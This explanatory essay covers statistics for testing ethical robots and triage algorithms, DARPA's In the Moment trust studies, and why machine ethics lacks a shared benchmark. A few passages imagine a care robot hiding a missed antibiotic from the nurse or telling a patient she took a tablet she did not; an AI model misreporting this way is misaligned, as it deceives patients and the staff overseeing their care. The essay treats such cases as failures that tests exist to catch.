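A robot that handles 28 medication cases without a failure could still have a failure rate of about one in ten. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of 28 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁸. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/28), or about 0.101.

The rule of three approximates this calculation. After no failures in n independent trials, the upper bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 28 trials it gives 10.7 per cent, which is slightly too high. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000, which is why failure-free driving distances have to be so long.

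GenEth agreed with the project's own ethicist on all 28 questions. But only 11 of those questions were new, and 11 matches leave an upper bound of 24 per cent on how often the two would disagree about new cases of the same kind. Repeating old cases does not help. If a rule-based robot always responds to the same input in the same way, a tester learns no more from 300 passes on the same case than from the first.

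When there are no failures, p(1 − p) is zero, so the ordinary standard-error formula gives an interval with no width and the robot appears to be certainly perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give this as one reason not to use the formula for small tests of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.) In their simulations, the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

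They recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones, which combine the data with a starting distribution of plausible values, called a prior. For a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 per cent. Their main simulations gave the Bayesian method an advantage, because the true scores were drawn from the distribution it used as its prior. When they tried mismatched priors, it generally still did at least as well as the standard formula. For clustered questions, a Bayesian model that represented the clusters was the only method they tried that gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

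### Telling two systems apart

Comparing two systems takes more data than most people expect. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists, and researchers conventionally aim for 80 per cent. Suppose one care robot is right 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, and each faces its own set of independent cases. The number of cases needed for each robot is approximately

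n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.8)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. The result is 7.85 × 0.25/0.01, or 196, so each robot needs about 200 cases. If the cases cluster as the GenEth answers did, with a design effect of 1.34, each robot needs about 260.

With 28 cases each, the power is about 18 per cent, so more than four out of five such studies would miss the difference. The few that found it would exaggerate its size, because with so few cases the observed gap between the robots has to be about 19 points to reach significance, almost double the true gap of 10. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Groß (2020), in *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, found evidence of it across 431 statistical results from another field that relies on small user studies, along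 with signs that researchers were more likely to publish positive findings.

### Agreement between a few raters

Inter-rater reliability is even harder to measure with a small sample. Two judges who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if they share no standard. Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa account for this. Kappa is (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is how often the judges would agree if each kept their own proportion of approvals and rejections but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

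Suppose two nurses judge the same 28 decisions by the care robot. They both approve 25, both reject one, and split over two, with each nurse rejecting one that the other approves. They agree on 26 of 28, or 93 per cent. Each nurse approves 26, so the agreement expected by chance is (26/28)² + (2/28)², or 87 per cent, and kappa is 0.46, which indicates moderate agreement. If they had both approved the one decision they both rejected, kappa would fall to −0.04, which indicates no agreement beyond chance. If they had instead both rejected one more of the decisions they both approved, kappa would rise to 0.63. In either case, they would still agree on 93 per cent of the decisions.

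More cases would make this number more precise, but only for these two nurses. A third nurse with unusual views would be in two of the three possible pairs and could single-handedly lower the average kappa. With so few raters, publishing the full table of answers is better than publishing only kappa.

The GenEth counts imply that, if each question had two options, pairs of outside ethicists agreed 77 per cent of the time on average. The program agreed with the ethicists more often, 85 per cent of the time, but so would anyone who usually sides with the majority. The 77 per cent also doesn't show how much the ethicists agreed beyond chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.54 if they chose the two kinds of answer equally often, but only about 0.27 if they chose one kind four times out of five. Anderson and Anderson's counts don't show how often the ethicists chose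 each kind.

### How large studies with people usually are

GenEth's test was small, but small samples are normal in research on how people use technology. In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) reviewed every paper from the 2014 meeting of CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. Among 560 studies that reported a sample size, the most common size was 12 people and the median was 18. Seventy per cent of the studies had fewer than 30 participants.

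Caine calculates that a typical experiment in which 17 people each try two conditions has a power of 0.49 to detect a large effect. That figure seems too low. It is the power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect. For a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations, the power would be about 0.87. Such experiments can therefore detect large effects fairly reliably, but they miss medium ones about half the time.

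Experiments with robots have similar problems. In *Have I Got the Power?*, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) examined two conferences on human-robot interaction from 2019 and 2020. Of 68 experiments with human participants, only five reported a power analysis, and two of those analyses were done after the experiment. In their worked example, detecting a medium difference between two groups with 80 per cent power requires 128 people. With 60 people, the power is about 47.5 per cent.

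Studies of healthcare robots are closer to the case of the patient and her tablets. Esterwood and Robert (2020), in *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)*, found 18 studies on personality in healthcare robotics, with 805 participants in total, or about 45 per study. They warn that samples of this size may miss real differences. A study that divided 44 people into two groups would have about 37 per cent power to detect the medium effect in Bartlett's example.

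These reviews are several years old and mostly cover studies of usability, trust or acceptance rather than ethical decisions, but they do indicate what to expect when a robotics group tests a moral robot with its usual methods. In such a test, a finding of "no significant difference" between an ethical robot and an ordinary one would mean very little.

### Getting more from few people

The simplest remedy is to use repeated measures, where each person tries both robots, so that differences between people largely cancel out. In another example from Bartlett and colleagues, this reduces the number of participants needed from 152 to 40. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly participants' two scores are correlated, and 40 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

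The same approach works for cases. Suppose both robots face the same cases, and only the 90 per cent robot is right in 12 per cent of them, while only the 80 per cent robot is right in 2 per cent. The number of cases needed falls from about 200 to about 100, and the same 100 cases are used for both robots.

People can also answer more questions each. *How Many Participants?* mentions an experiment on attention in which 20 people doing 10 trials each, or 8 people doing 50, would have been enough to detect a large effect. This works for attention because a person can repeat the same task many times without the task changing. But a patient who has just learned that one robot reports her to the nurse will not behave naturally with the second. Half the patients should meet the robots in the opposite order, but that won't restore the trust of someone who now hides her tablets. Asking eight people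 more questions also doesn't show what other people think.

Bayesian methods let researchers carry information from one study to the next. In *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, Campos and Adorno (2024) used these methods to analyse their experiments with a virtual agent and a humanoid robot, partly so that later researchers could use the results as priors.

With few participants, the result of a Bayesian analysis can depend too heavily on the prior. After 10 trials without a failure, an analysis that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 24 per cent. If the researchers add 90 failure-free trials from an earlier robot, the bound drops to about 3 per cent. That is a fair conclusion if the earlier robot made the same decisions for similar patients. If it only reminded healthy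 volunteers to take vitamins, the 3 per cent figure is misleading. Researchers should therefore publish the result with and without the earlier data.

In a sequential design, researchers look at the results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. They have to plan this in advance. Testing at the usual 5 per cent threshold after each of five equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false positive to about 14 per cent.

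A simple plan for safety tests is to stop at the first failure and pass the robot only after 59 clean trials, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 5 per cent. A robot that fails one time in five will on average be rejected after five trials, so the remaining participants are not exposed to it. A good robot still needs all 59 trials, so the plan saves effort mainly on robots that should not pass.

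Pooling across sites helps when no single hospital has enough patients. Patients at one site share nurses, routines and a physical layout, so sites are clusters too. If ρ is 0.05, 60 patients at three sites provide about as much information as 31 independent patients, while 60 patients at twelve sites provide as much as 50. Many small sites are therefore better than a few large ones, if they all use the same procedure and scoring.

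In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the results. This adds no information, but it prevents them from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. If a study rates a robot on ten unrelated qualities, and the robot is no better than its rival on any of them, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one comparison will reach significance (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Groß registered his own study before running the statistics and labelled one later addition as exploratory, so readers know to trust it less. GenEth's test had no fixed pass mark. If Anderson and Anderson had committed in advance to, say, 80 per cent agreement with outside ethicists on new questions, readers would know whether the program passed.

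### When a small study is enough

Some groups will always be hard to recruit. Bartlett and colleagues accept that a study with low statistical power can be justified if it involves, for example, very old people, provided the researchers report the power and word their conclusions cautiously. They add that it may be unethical to take up vulnerable people's time with a study that is unlikely to teach much. Both points apply to a trial of a care robot with ten frail patients, and the best reason to run one is to look for failures.

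One clear failure can refute a claim of safety. If a manufacturer claims that its robot never hides a missed antibiotic from the nurse, a single household where it does so disproves the claim. A failure is also strong evidence against a claim that such events are very rare. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the chance of seeing any failure in ten independent trials would be about 1 per cent. A failure is only weak evidence against a more modest claim, such as a failure rate of one in ten, because a robot with that rate would fail at least once in ten trials about 65 per cent of the time.

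The failure does have to be clear. If the robot told a patient she had taken a tablet when its own record showed she had not, testers don't need a panel of judges to identify the failure. If it told her daughter about the refusal, and half the judges consider that a betrayal and half a kindness, the testers have found a disagreement rather than a failure. Testers should also check the robot's records to make sure they didn't cause the failure themselves, for instance by loading the wrong medication schedule.

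Small studies are also good at finding common problems, as Caine argues in defence of small usability tests. A problem that affects one patient in three has an 87 per cent chance of turning up among five patients, and the developers can then fix it without knowing exactly how common it was. Showing that the fix worked is much harder, because seeing no further trouble in five patients is still compatible with a problem that affects up to 45 per cent of patients.

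## How can a system be tested when few specialists are available?

Developers of a program that decides which casualty a combat medic treats first would want to test it with combat medics, but there are few of them and they are rarely available. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has been working within that limit since 2022 in a programme called In the Moment.

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes a programme on decisions about which trusted experts disagree. The programme's manager, Matt Turek, explains that ordinary AI tests score a system against outcomes that people have already agreed are right. Without that agreement, his researchers measure how closely an algorithm's priorities match a particular person's, and whether a close match makes that person more willing to let it make decisions.

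### Matching an algorithm to a medic

Researchers first give a medic a series of triage cases in which every choice has a drawback. From the answers, they work out how strongly each of several "decision attributes" influences the medic's choices. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, uses four. Merit focus is how much someone prioritizes patients by their moral responsibility for the situation, and affiliation focus is how much someone prioritizes members of their own unit. The other two are how much weight the medic gives to personal safety, and whether the medic searches for more casualties or stays with the current ones.

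The researchers then set an aligned algorithm to a target close to the medic's scores and a misaligned algorithm to a target far from them. A baseline algorithm has no target. The medic sees each algorithm's decisions, rates how far to trust it, and says which one to delegate to. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier rounds in detail. In those rounds, participants saw only the decisions and did not know whether a person or a machine had made them. Hiding the source reduces the bias against machines that Garcia and colleagues found, although participants can still guess.

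*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to build the aligned algorithm. A language model reads the case and predicts, from 0 to 100, how much of the attribute each option would show. The program then picks the option whose score is nearest the target. In one example, the patients are a soldier from the medic's own unit and an enemy, and the target for favouring one's own side is 90. The model scores treating the soldier at 100 and treating the enemy at 0. These scores are 10 and 90 points from the target, so the program chooses to treat the soldier. An inspector can check the target and both scores, which is an advantage over a language model that outputs only a choice.

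Adams and colleagues measure alignment by comparing the average score of the algorithm's choices with the target, and a perfect match scores 1. The aligned algorithm did 31 per cent better than the baseline on average. But an algorithm can match a medic's average while making a different decision in every case. Suppose a medic faces ten cases and favours their own unit only in the five where the injuries are comparable. The medic's average is then 50. An algorithm that favours the unit only in the other five, where the enemy is worse hurt, also averages 50 and gets a perfect score.

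Cohn and colleagues compare the whole spread of a person's scores instead of the average. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares each of two distributions with the midpoint between them and is 0 when they are identical. In a simplified example with two options, the divergence between a medic who chooses to save the larger group 80 per cent of the time and an algorithm that does so 70 per cent of the time is about 0.01. If the algorithm does so 20 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.28. The measure keeps more information than an average, but it does not record which answer was given to which question.

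### What 64 medics preferred

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and an Army division in Hawaii. Fifty-two were combat medics, and most of the others were nurses, paramedics, emergency technicians or physician assistants. The analysis covers 64 of them. The slides give no reason for the absence of the other 11, which could have affected the results if, for example, they quit because they disliked the algorithms.

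When the researchers matched algorithms on a single attribute, 63 medics gave three trust ratings each, for a total of 189, and the correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22. When they matched on several attributes at once, 64 medics gave four ratings each, for a total of 256, and the correlation was 0.23.

These correlations are modest. Squaring 0.22 gives 0.048, so alignment accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. If both measures follow a bell-shaped distribution and someone picks two ratings at random, the better-aligned algorithm will have the higher trust rating about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no link. A few answers give only a rough idea of a medic's priorities, which probably lowers the measured correlation. But the researchers deliberately chose the most and least aligned targets, which usually makes a correlation higher than it would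 be among algorithms that differ less.

Without repeated measures, the study would probably have found no statistically significant correlation. If each of the 63 medics had rated only one algorithm, a correlation would have had to reach about 0.25 to be significant. The study would have needed about 160 medics to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.22. Repeated ratings help by separating a medic's view of each algorithm from how trusting that medic is in general. However, the extra ratings are clustered and come from the same few dozen people in two military organizations.

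The medics also chose the aligned algorithm over the baseline in 85 per cent of forced choices. This is compatible with a correlation of only 0.22, because a choice between two algorithms cancels out each medic's general level of trust and counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. The result is also fairly solid. Even if all of a medic's choices counted as one observation, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 74 to 92 per cent.

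Kitware, which developed the algorithms Adams and colleagues describe, has published two versions of a DARPA target of 85 per cent. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) gives it as the share of human decisions delegated to AI, while *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives it as how often people prefer an aligned algorithm to a baseline one. Only the second matches what McVay and colleagues measured, so it does not follow that medics would delegate 85 per cent of their decisions. A medic who would rather keep every decision, but finds the aligned algorithm less bad than the baseline, still counts towards the 85 per cent. The difference matters because the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, aims at delegation with no human supervising the decisions.

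DARPA's original plan also included decisions by a human triage professional as a control. The design in the slides includes only algorithms, so it cannot show whether medics would trust the aligned algorithm as much as they trust a colleague.

### Earlier rounds and the published paper

An earlier study by Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. Its 32 participants included military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. It tested two attributes, concern for saving as many lives as possible and concern for patients' quality of life after treatment. Cohn and colleagues think they asked too few questions. They asked about 12 per attribute, but their preliminary analyses had suggested 30 to 50 per scenario.

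The small sample may also explain the negative result. If the true correlation is 0.22, a study of 32 people giving one rating each would detect it less than a quarter of the time. These participants gave more than one rating, so their study had a better chance, but its negative result is still weak evidence that alignment has no effect.

For the next study, the researchers added scores showing how badly each patient was hurt and shortened the scenarios. This time, alignment predicted trust for saving the most lives but not for quality of life. They then developed a new way of scoring the attributes, based on a separate group's answers, and applied it to the same data. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but a second scoring method tried after a disappointing result will sometimes succeed by luck, so this one needs a test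 on new participants. The results from McVay and colleagues are only partly reassuring, because their four attributes include neither of these two.

The programme's peer-reviewed paper, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), reports two studies. In the first, alignment between decision-makers predicted trust across six attributes in a mass-casualty scenario. The second used more realistic medical details and two types of algorithm, and alignment predicted both trust and willingness to use the algorithm. These results make it less likely that the slides report a fluke. But the slides and the paper come from the same programme, so a flaw in their shared design could affect both.

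One such flaw could be the way researchers choose attributes. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines an attribute as something other than competence and expertise that shapes an expert's difficult decisions. There is no standard set, and the aim is to find attributes that predict trust. If researchers try many and keep the ones that work, this selection partly produces the finding that alignment on those attributes predicts trust, unless the finding comes from new participants. DARPA's related *SBIR* call for proposals of August 2025 still asks researchers to validate the hypothesis that attributes are measurable and linked to people's decisions.

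### Civilians in place of medics

In its answers to applicants, DARPA says it prefers military participants but allows an "analogous" civilian population if military participants are difficult to recruit. For *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) deliberately recruited 263 civilians with no medical or triage training, 45 through MTurk, Amazon's site for paid online tasks, and 218 through Reddit. Participants made choices in four triage cases, then rated their trust in decision-makers who had made the same choice or the opposite one in similar cases.

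The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 in the MTurk group and 0.15 in the Reddit group, close to the medics' figures. But alignment meant something different here, where an algorithm counted as aligned if it made the same choice as the participant, whatever the priorities behind that choice. The similar correlations suggest that people tend to trust those who choose as they would. Civilians may be good participants for studying that tendency, but because the definitions differ, the results do not show that civilians can replace medics in general.

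People without medical training are poor substitutes for medics where trust in the system should depend on training. Suppose an algorithm's priorities match a participant's, but it fails to put a tourniquet on a bleeding leg. A medic might notice and stop trusting it, while a Reddit user might not. Civilian paramedics and emergency nurses are much closer substitutes, though few of them will have had to choose between treating a colleague and treating an enemy.

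The results from the larger sample are also less certain than the paper suggests. The p-values for the correlations match those obtained by treating each participant's eight ratings as independent, so they don't account for similarities between ratings from the same person. A separate regression allowed for differences between participants and between scenarios. Among participants who could open an explanation by pressing a button, the estimated odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant (p = 0.02). If half the participants would have trusted a decision-maker who disagreed with them, about 65 per cent would have trusted one who agreed.

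Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter, which may be true, but their study does not establish it. Neither displaying an explanation automatically nor leaving it out had a statistically significant effect compared with the button. There was also no statistically significant evidence that explanations worked better when the decision-maker agreed with the participant.

Civilians could instead try out the study first, to save the medics' time. They can find confusing wording, broken software and questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, so that researchers can fix or remove these before the medics take part.

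### Virtual reality as a check on questionnaires

A medic might answer a questionnaire as if blame were irrelevant, then walk past a wounded attacker in an emergency. McVay and colleagues therefore also put participants in a virtual-reality triage scene where they could act more freely. They report that the questionnaire scores predicted the order in which participants treated patients, whom they evacuated, how they tagged patients, how close they stayed to patients and how they responded to a threat.

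This check is useful because an algorithm matched to a medic's questionnaire answers helps little if the medic behaves differently. But the slides give no effect sizes. If the researchers tested each of the four attributes against each of the five behaviours, about one of the 20 results would reach significance by chance even if no attribute predicted any behaviour.

Virtual reality also introduces errors. *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance*, a study of emergency responders, reports that unfamiliarity with the equipment may have hindered participants. The simulator also occasionally failed to register a treatment that someone had placed slightly off target. A medic who seems to be neglecting a patient may therefore be struggling with the controller. Many participants, especially trainees, also rated patients as more urgent than they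 were, because they based their ratings on the patient's condition before treatment. Researchers could mistake such errors of inexperience for moral priorities.

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the programme's methods in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how researchers used desktop scenarios and then virtual reality to measure participants' attributes, including merit focus, affiliation focus, and the quality and quantity of life. Participants then reviewed decisions by a "medic" whose priorities did or did not match theirs and said whether they would delegate to it, learning only afterwards that it was an AI.

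Dstl's March 2026 account gives no results or sample size. It suggests that greater confidence in delegating could save lives by letting medics triage and treat more people quickly. That would be true only if the algorithm made good decisions, which a participant's willingness to delegate does not show.

### Trusting an algorithm with the wrong priorities

People's trust in an algorithm that shares their priorities does not show that those priorities are right. In another case from Adams and colleagues, a bomber is bleeding heavily from the abdomen and a victim of the bomb is bleeding moderately from the arm. The baseline algorithm treats the bomber, whose wound is more urgent. The aligned algorithm, set to weigh blame heavily, treats the victim because the bomber intended to cause harm. A medic who shares that view will probably trust the aligned algorithm more, which counts as a success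 in the study.

However, Article 12 of the *1949 Geneva Convention I*, in the Centre for International Law's text, allows "only urgent medical reasons" to determine who gets treatment first. It also bans adverse distinctions based on nationality, political opinions and similar criteria. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise says that medical reasons, but not nationality, can justify priority. It adds that a later protocol extended the protection of the wounded to civilians who refrain from hostilities. On the facts given, the baseline algorithm chose the patient who would have priority under international law.

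In the case of the soldier and the enemy, the medic's instructions are to treat American and non-American casualties neutrally. The soldier has substantial internal injuries, which may be a good medical reason to treat him first. But the aligned algorithm selects him because he has a closer group affiliation. Even if he is the right patient, the algorithm selected him without moral competence, and it might make the same choice if the enemy were worse hurt.

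The terms for favouring one's own group have become milder. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) counted it as a lack of fairness in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, an earlier study of triage algorithms. Adams and colleagues called it "ingroup bias", and McVay and colleagues call it "affiliation focus". With a neutral name, participants are less likely to hide a preference out of embarrassment, but it is also easier to forget that some preferences are faults.

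Suppose that half of 64 medics always put their own unit first, however badly anyone else is hurt. If every medic prefers the algorithm that shares their priorities, the aligned algorithms are chosen 100 per cent of the time, even though half of them break the Geneva Convention. The aligned algorithms would also be chosen 100 per cent of the time if none of the medics were biased.

DARPA replies that the programme deals with decisions that have no right answer and on which trusted experts disagree. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) offers some outside support, arguing that the values involved in triage depend too much on context for a single gold standard and that even experts may not converge on consistent preferences.

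The reply is convincing for some of these decisions, such as whether to stay with two casualties or search for a third. That choice depends on what the medic might find, and sensible medics can differ. The reply is much less convincing for blame and loyalty to one's unit. If some medics would treat a lightly wounded comrade before a dying enemy and others would not, their disagreement does not make both choices acceptable. Dstl's example of affiliation focus is milder because it assumes comparable injuries, so loyalty would only break a tie. Even then, the Convention would not allow a medic to treat an enemy second because of nationality.

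Turek draws an analogy with radiologists, who sometimes disagree about the edge of an organ in a scan. Researchers therefore test whether an algorithm's outline falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. But radiologists are all trying to find the organ's real edge, whereas medics who disagree about blame are not making slightly different measurements of the same thing. The analogy also suggests a gap in the alignment score, because an algorithm that exactly copies the most extreme medic scores perfectly, while the radiology test would reject an outline far outside the experts' range.

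Trust is still worth measuring, because medics may ignore a good algorithm they do not trust. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether it is rational to delegate to an agent depends on its accuracy and the actions available to it, as well as on shared values. The programme could test whether medics' trust responds to accuracy. Military doctors and a lawyer could first identify decisions that clearly break medical or legal rules. Researchers could then put a few of these among the aligned algorithm's decisions and see whether trust falls. This would not require more medics, since the same 64 could rate the same number of algorithms.

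## Why is there no shared benchmark for machine ethics?

A benchmark is a fixed test that many teams run on their own systems to compare scores. Dennis and colleagues want one for machine ethics, and point out that benchmarks have considerably advanced other areas of AI, such as image recognition. The In the Moment researchers wrote their own triage cases and alignment scores, and changed both between rounds. Anderson and Anderson wrote their own 28 questions for GenEth. Because the tests were different, their results cannot show which machine chooses better.

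A benchmark needs cases, an input format systems can read, a reference standard, and a metric that turns answers into a score. In ImageNet, a benchmark for image recognition, the cases are photographs, the input format is an image file, the reference standard is the label people gave each photograph, and the metric is the percentage of labels a program gets right. A benchmark for care robots would need the same four parts, but nobody has yet combined them in a form that other teams have adopted.

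### Four attempts

In 2018, Bjørgen and colleagues crowdsourced a small set of dilemmas as a step towards a benchmark. Dennis and Slavkovik, who were among those colleagues, acknowledged in a later paper that the dilemmas were in ordinary prose and that nobody had put them into a form a program could use or checked whether they made good test cases. Two teams could therefore turn the same dilemma into quite different inputs, and their scores would not be comparable.

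*A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2022) offers seven cases based on published research and informal conversations with care workers, elderly patients and their families. In one, a monitoring robot follows a patient who is visiting a bedridden neighbour. If the robot goes in, it films the neighbour in her own room, and if it stays outside, nobody is watching the patient. It could wait for the usual length of a visit and then go in, or it could call a care worker, but that might take the worker away from someone who needs help more.

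In another case, from the Andersons' work, a patient refuses a tablet and the robot can either record the refusal or report it. Ramanayake and Nallur suggest that the choice should depend on how dangerous a missed dose is and whether the patient has a condition, such as dementia, that stops her from deciding for herself. They also suggest reminding her a few times before reporting. These suggestions are more useful to a tester than the dilemma alone because they indicate which details to vary.

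However, the seven cases have no reference answers or metric, and they need translating into a form a program can read. The lack of answers is deliberate, because Ramanayake and Nallur care less about which option a robot takes than about whether its makers chose that behaviour on purpose. They want a care home to be able to compare the behaviour with its own policy.

The other two attempts are environments that a learning program can use directly, unlike the prose cases. Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) added moral annotations to fifteen text-based adventure games, so testers can see what wrongs a program commits while it tries to win. Scheirlinck and colleagues (2023) built a simulated electricity network in which programs take ethical values into account when they distribute energy. Both environments cover a narrow range of decisions. A program that distributes electricity fairly could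 not take the medication test, because it cannot read the case or message a nurse.

Dennis and colleagues know of no team that uses any of these four sets except the team that made it. Their paper is not a systematic review, so they may have missed some users, but they would probably have noticed a widely used benchmark.

### What a benchmark's designers have to decide

Dennis and colleagues set out four challenges that existing benchmarks do not meet. Designers have to specify which ability they are testing, how people or machines will use the output, which moral features count, and what to do when there is no single right answer.

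Whether a benchmark tests moral judgement, option assessment or moral choice affects which machines can take it. Some machines compare the moral qualities of their options. Others filter out forbidden options and then pick whichever remaining one best suits the task. A care robot with such a filter can take a test of moral choice, but it cannot assess whether a second reminder is morally better than telling the nurse if both are permitted. Benchmark designers also have to decide whether a machine must justify its choices and whether it loses marks for answering the same case differently on another day.

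The relevant test cases depend on how the machine's output will be used. In a well-known example by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he breaks into Carla's house and takes some of hers. A machine could advise Hal, but Hal would do the breaking in, so the case suits a test of machines that give advice. Testing a care robot with access to the medicine cupboard would require a different version, in which the robot itself must decide whether to give one resident's tablets to another.

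Developers also disagree about which features of a situation are moral. GenEth's designers treat a robot's readiness for its task as an ethical duty, which governs when it recharges. Dennis and colleagues remark that people would not normally consider recharging an ethical decision, but it does seem to be one when someone's safety depends on it. Ramanayake and Nallur describe a robot with a low battery whose patient has told it to wait outside the bathroom. If it leaves to charge, it may be absent when she falls, but if it stays, it may not have enough power to help her later.

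Some machines apply rules without weighing values, so they will do badly on a benchmark that awards marks for weighing the right values, even when they choose well. Programs based on Kant's categorical imperative check whether someone is using a person merely as a means, which gives little guidance on how to balance a patient's health against her privacy. A program that follows the laws of war may refuse to attack a cultural site because a rule forbids it, without representing any value that the rule protects.

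Most of the argument has been about the lack of a unique right answer, which some claim makes a benchmark impossible. Even if everyone agreed on the answers, somebody would still have to pay to maintain the benchmark. Dennis and colleagues think this should be a community project with contributors from many cultures. Small groups building prototypes have little reason to take on that work.

### One refusal, three machines

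Even if everyone agreed that the care robot should tell the nurse when a patient twice refuses an antibiotic for a serious infection, a tester would still have to rewrite the case for each kind of machine. Each time, the tester would settle part of the moral problem in advance.

| Machine | What the tester writes | What this settles in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-based system | A list of facts and possible actions | Which facts matter, and that the drug is critical |
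| Learning system | A simulated home with consequences and rewards | How much a missed dose matters compared with her privacy |
| Language model | A description in words, and a tool for messaging the nurse | Which details to mention, and in what tone |

In the logic-based version, the facts might be that the patient has refused twice, that the drug is on the critical list, that she is capable of making her own decisions, and that the robot can remind, report or do nothing. GenEth could not use these facts, because it needs a number for each duty. A Kantian program would need information about whether anyone was using the patient as a means. The same case must therefore be written in several ways, even for logic-based systems.

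A system that uses reinforcement learning needs a simulated home where it can try each action thousands of times. The tester has to decide how often a report leads to the patient taking her tablet, and usually has to set the rewards as well. If the penalty is 10 for a missed antibiotic and 1 for reporting her, reporting is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance that she takes the tablet by more than 10 percentage points. If the penalty for reporting is 3, the threshold rises to 30 points. The tester therefore makes the moral trade-off by choosing the penalties, and the program only has to learn it. A better benchmark would let each team set its own rewards and would count missed doses and needless reports separately.

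A tester can describe a case to a language model in a paragraph, but the wording can give away the answer. "She refuses her life-saving antibiotic" can prompt a different response from "she doesn't want her tablet". To test moral choice, the tester also has to give the model a way to act, such as sending a message, and see whether it does.

If all three machines scored 90 per cent, the scores would not mean the same thing, because the logic-based system was given the drug's importance as a fact, while the language model had to infer it. Dennis and colleagues suggest that contributors of cases should specify the kind of machine and the information it would realistically have at the start. One way to apply this would be to put all three machines in the same simulated bedroom and let each team write the software that translates the sensor data. The score would then also measure the translation.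 This is appropriate for validation because a robot that misreads the label on a bottle can do as much harm as one with bad priorities.

### Trolley problems as an exam

The philosopher Travis LaCroix thinks researchers have been using the wrong cases. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), he objects to scoring machines on dilemmas. His main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that showed people around the world a driverless car about to crash and asked which of two outcomes they preferred, such as sparing the passengers or the pedestrians. The game collected nearly 40 million data points. Players tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

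The Moral Machine game can serve as a benchmark if a car is scored on how closely its choices match the players' answers. Edmond Awad, one of the game's creators, has said that its original purpose was purely descriptive, but he and two of his co-authors also helped write a proposal to automate such decisions by combining people's votes. LaCroix objects that what people prefer in a survey isn't necessarily what a car ought to do.

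LaCroix's more distinctive objection is that using a moral dilemma to mark a machine right or wrong is a category mistake, because dilemmas serve a different purpose in philosophy. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in a paper about abortion. Most people would divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone into its path to save five. Philosophers compare such cases to find out what explains the difference. Foot's explanation was that duties not to harm people usually outweigh duties to help them. If you have these intuitions, this principle may explain why. Philosophers choose dilemmas because they are hard, and comparing them does not establish which option is right.

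This argument is convincing for dilemmas on which thoughtful people remain divided, but less so for some of the Moral Machine's other comparisons. A car that ran over a child to spare a cat would have made a mistake, and a tester could say so without a theory of ethics. LaCroix also accepts that testers could use dilemmas for validation if philosophers had established the correct moral theory. The problem, then, is that these dilemmas lack known answers, which many everyday cases have.

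LaCroix objects that researchers often present agreement with a survey as if it were a measure of ethics. A manufacturer could then advertise a high-scoring car as more ethical than its rivals. A more accurate label would meet much of this objection. LaCroix agrees that if there are no objective moral facts, public opinion would be the closest thing available and the Moral Machine would be the right tool, but says the objection still applies.

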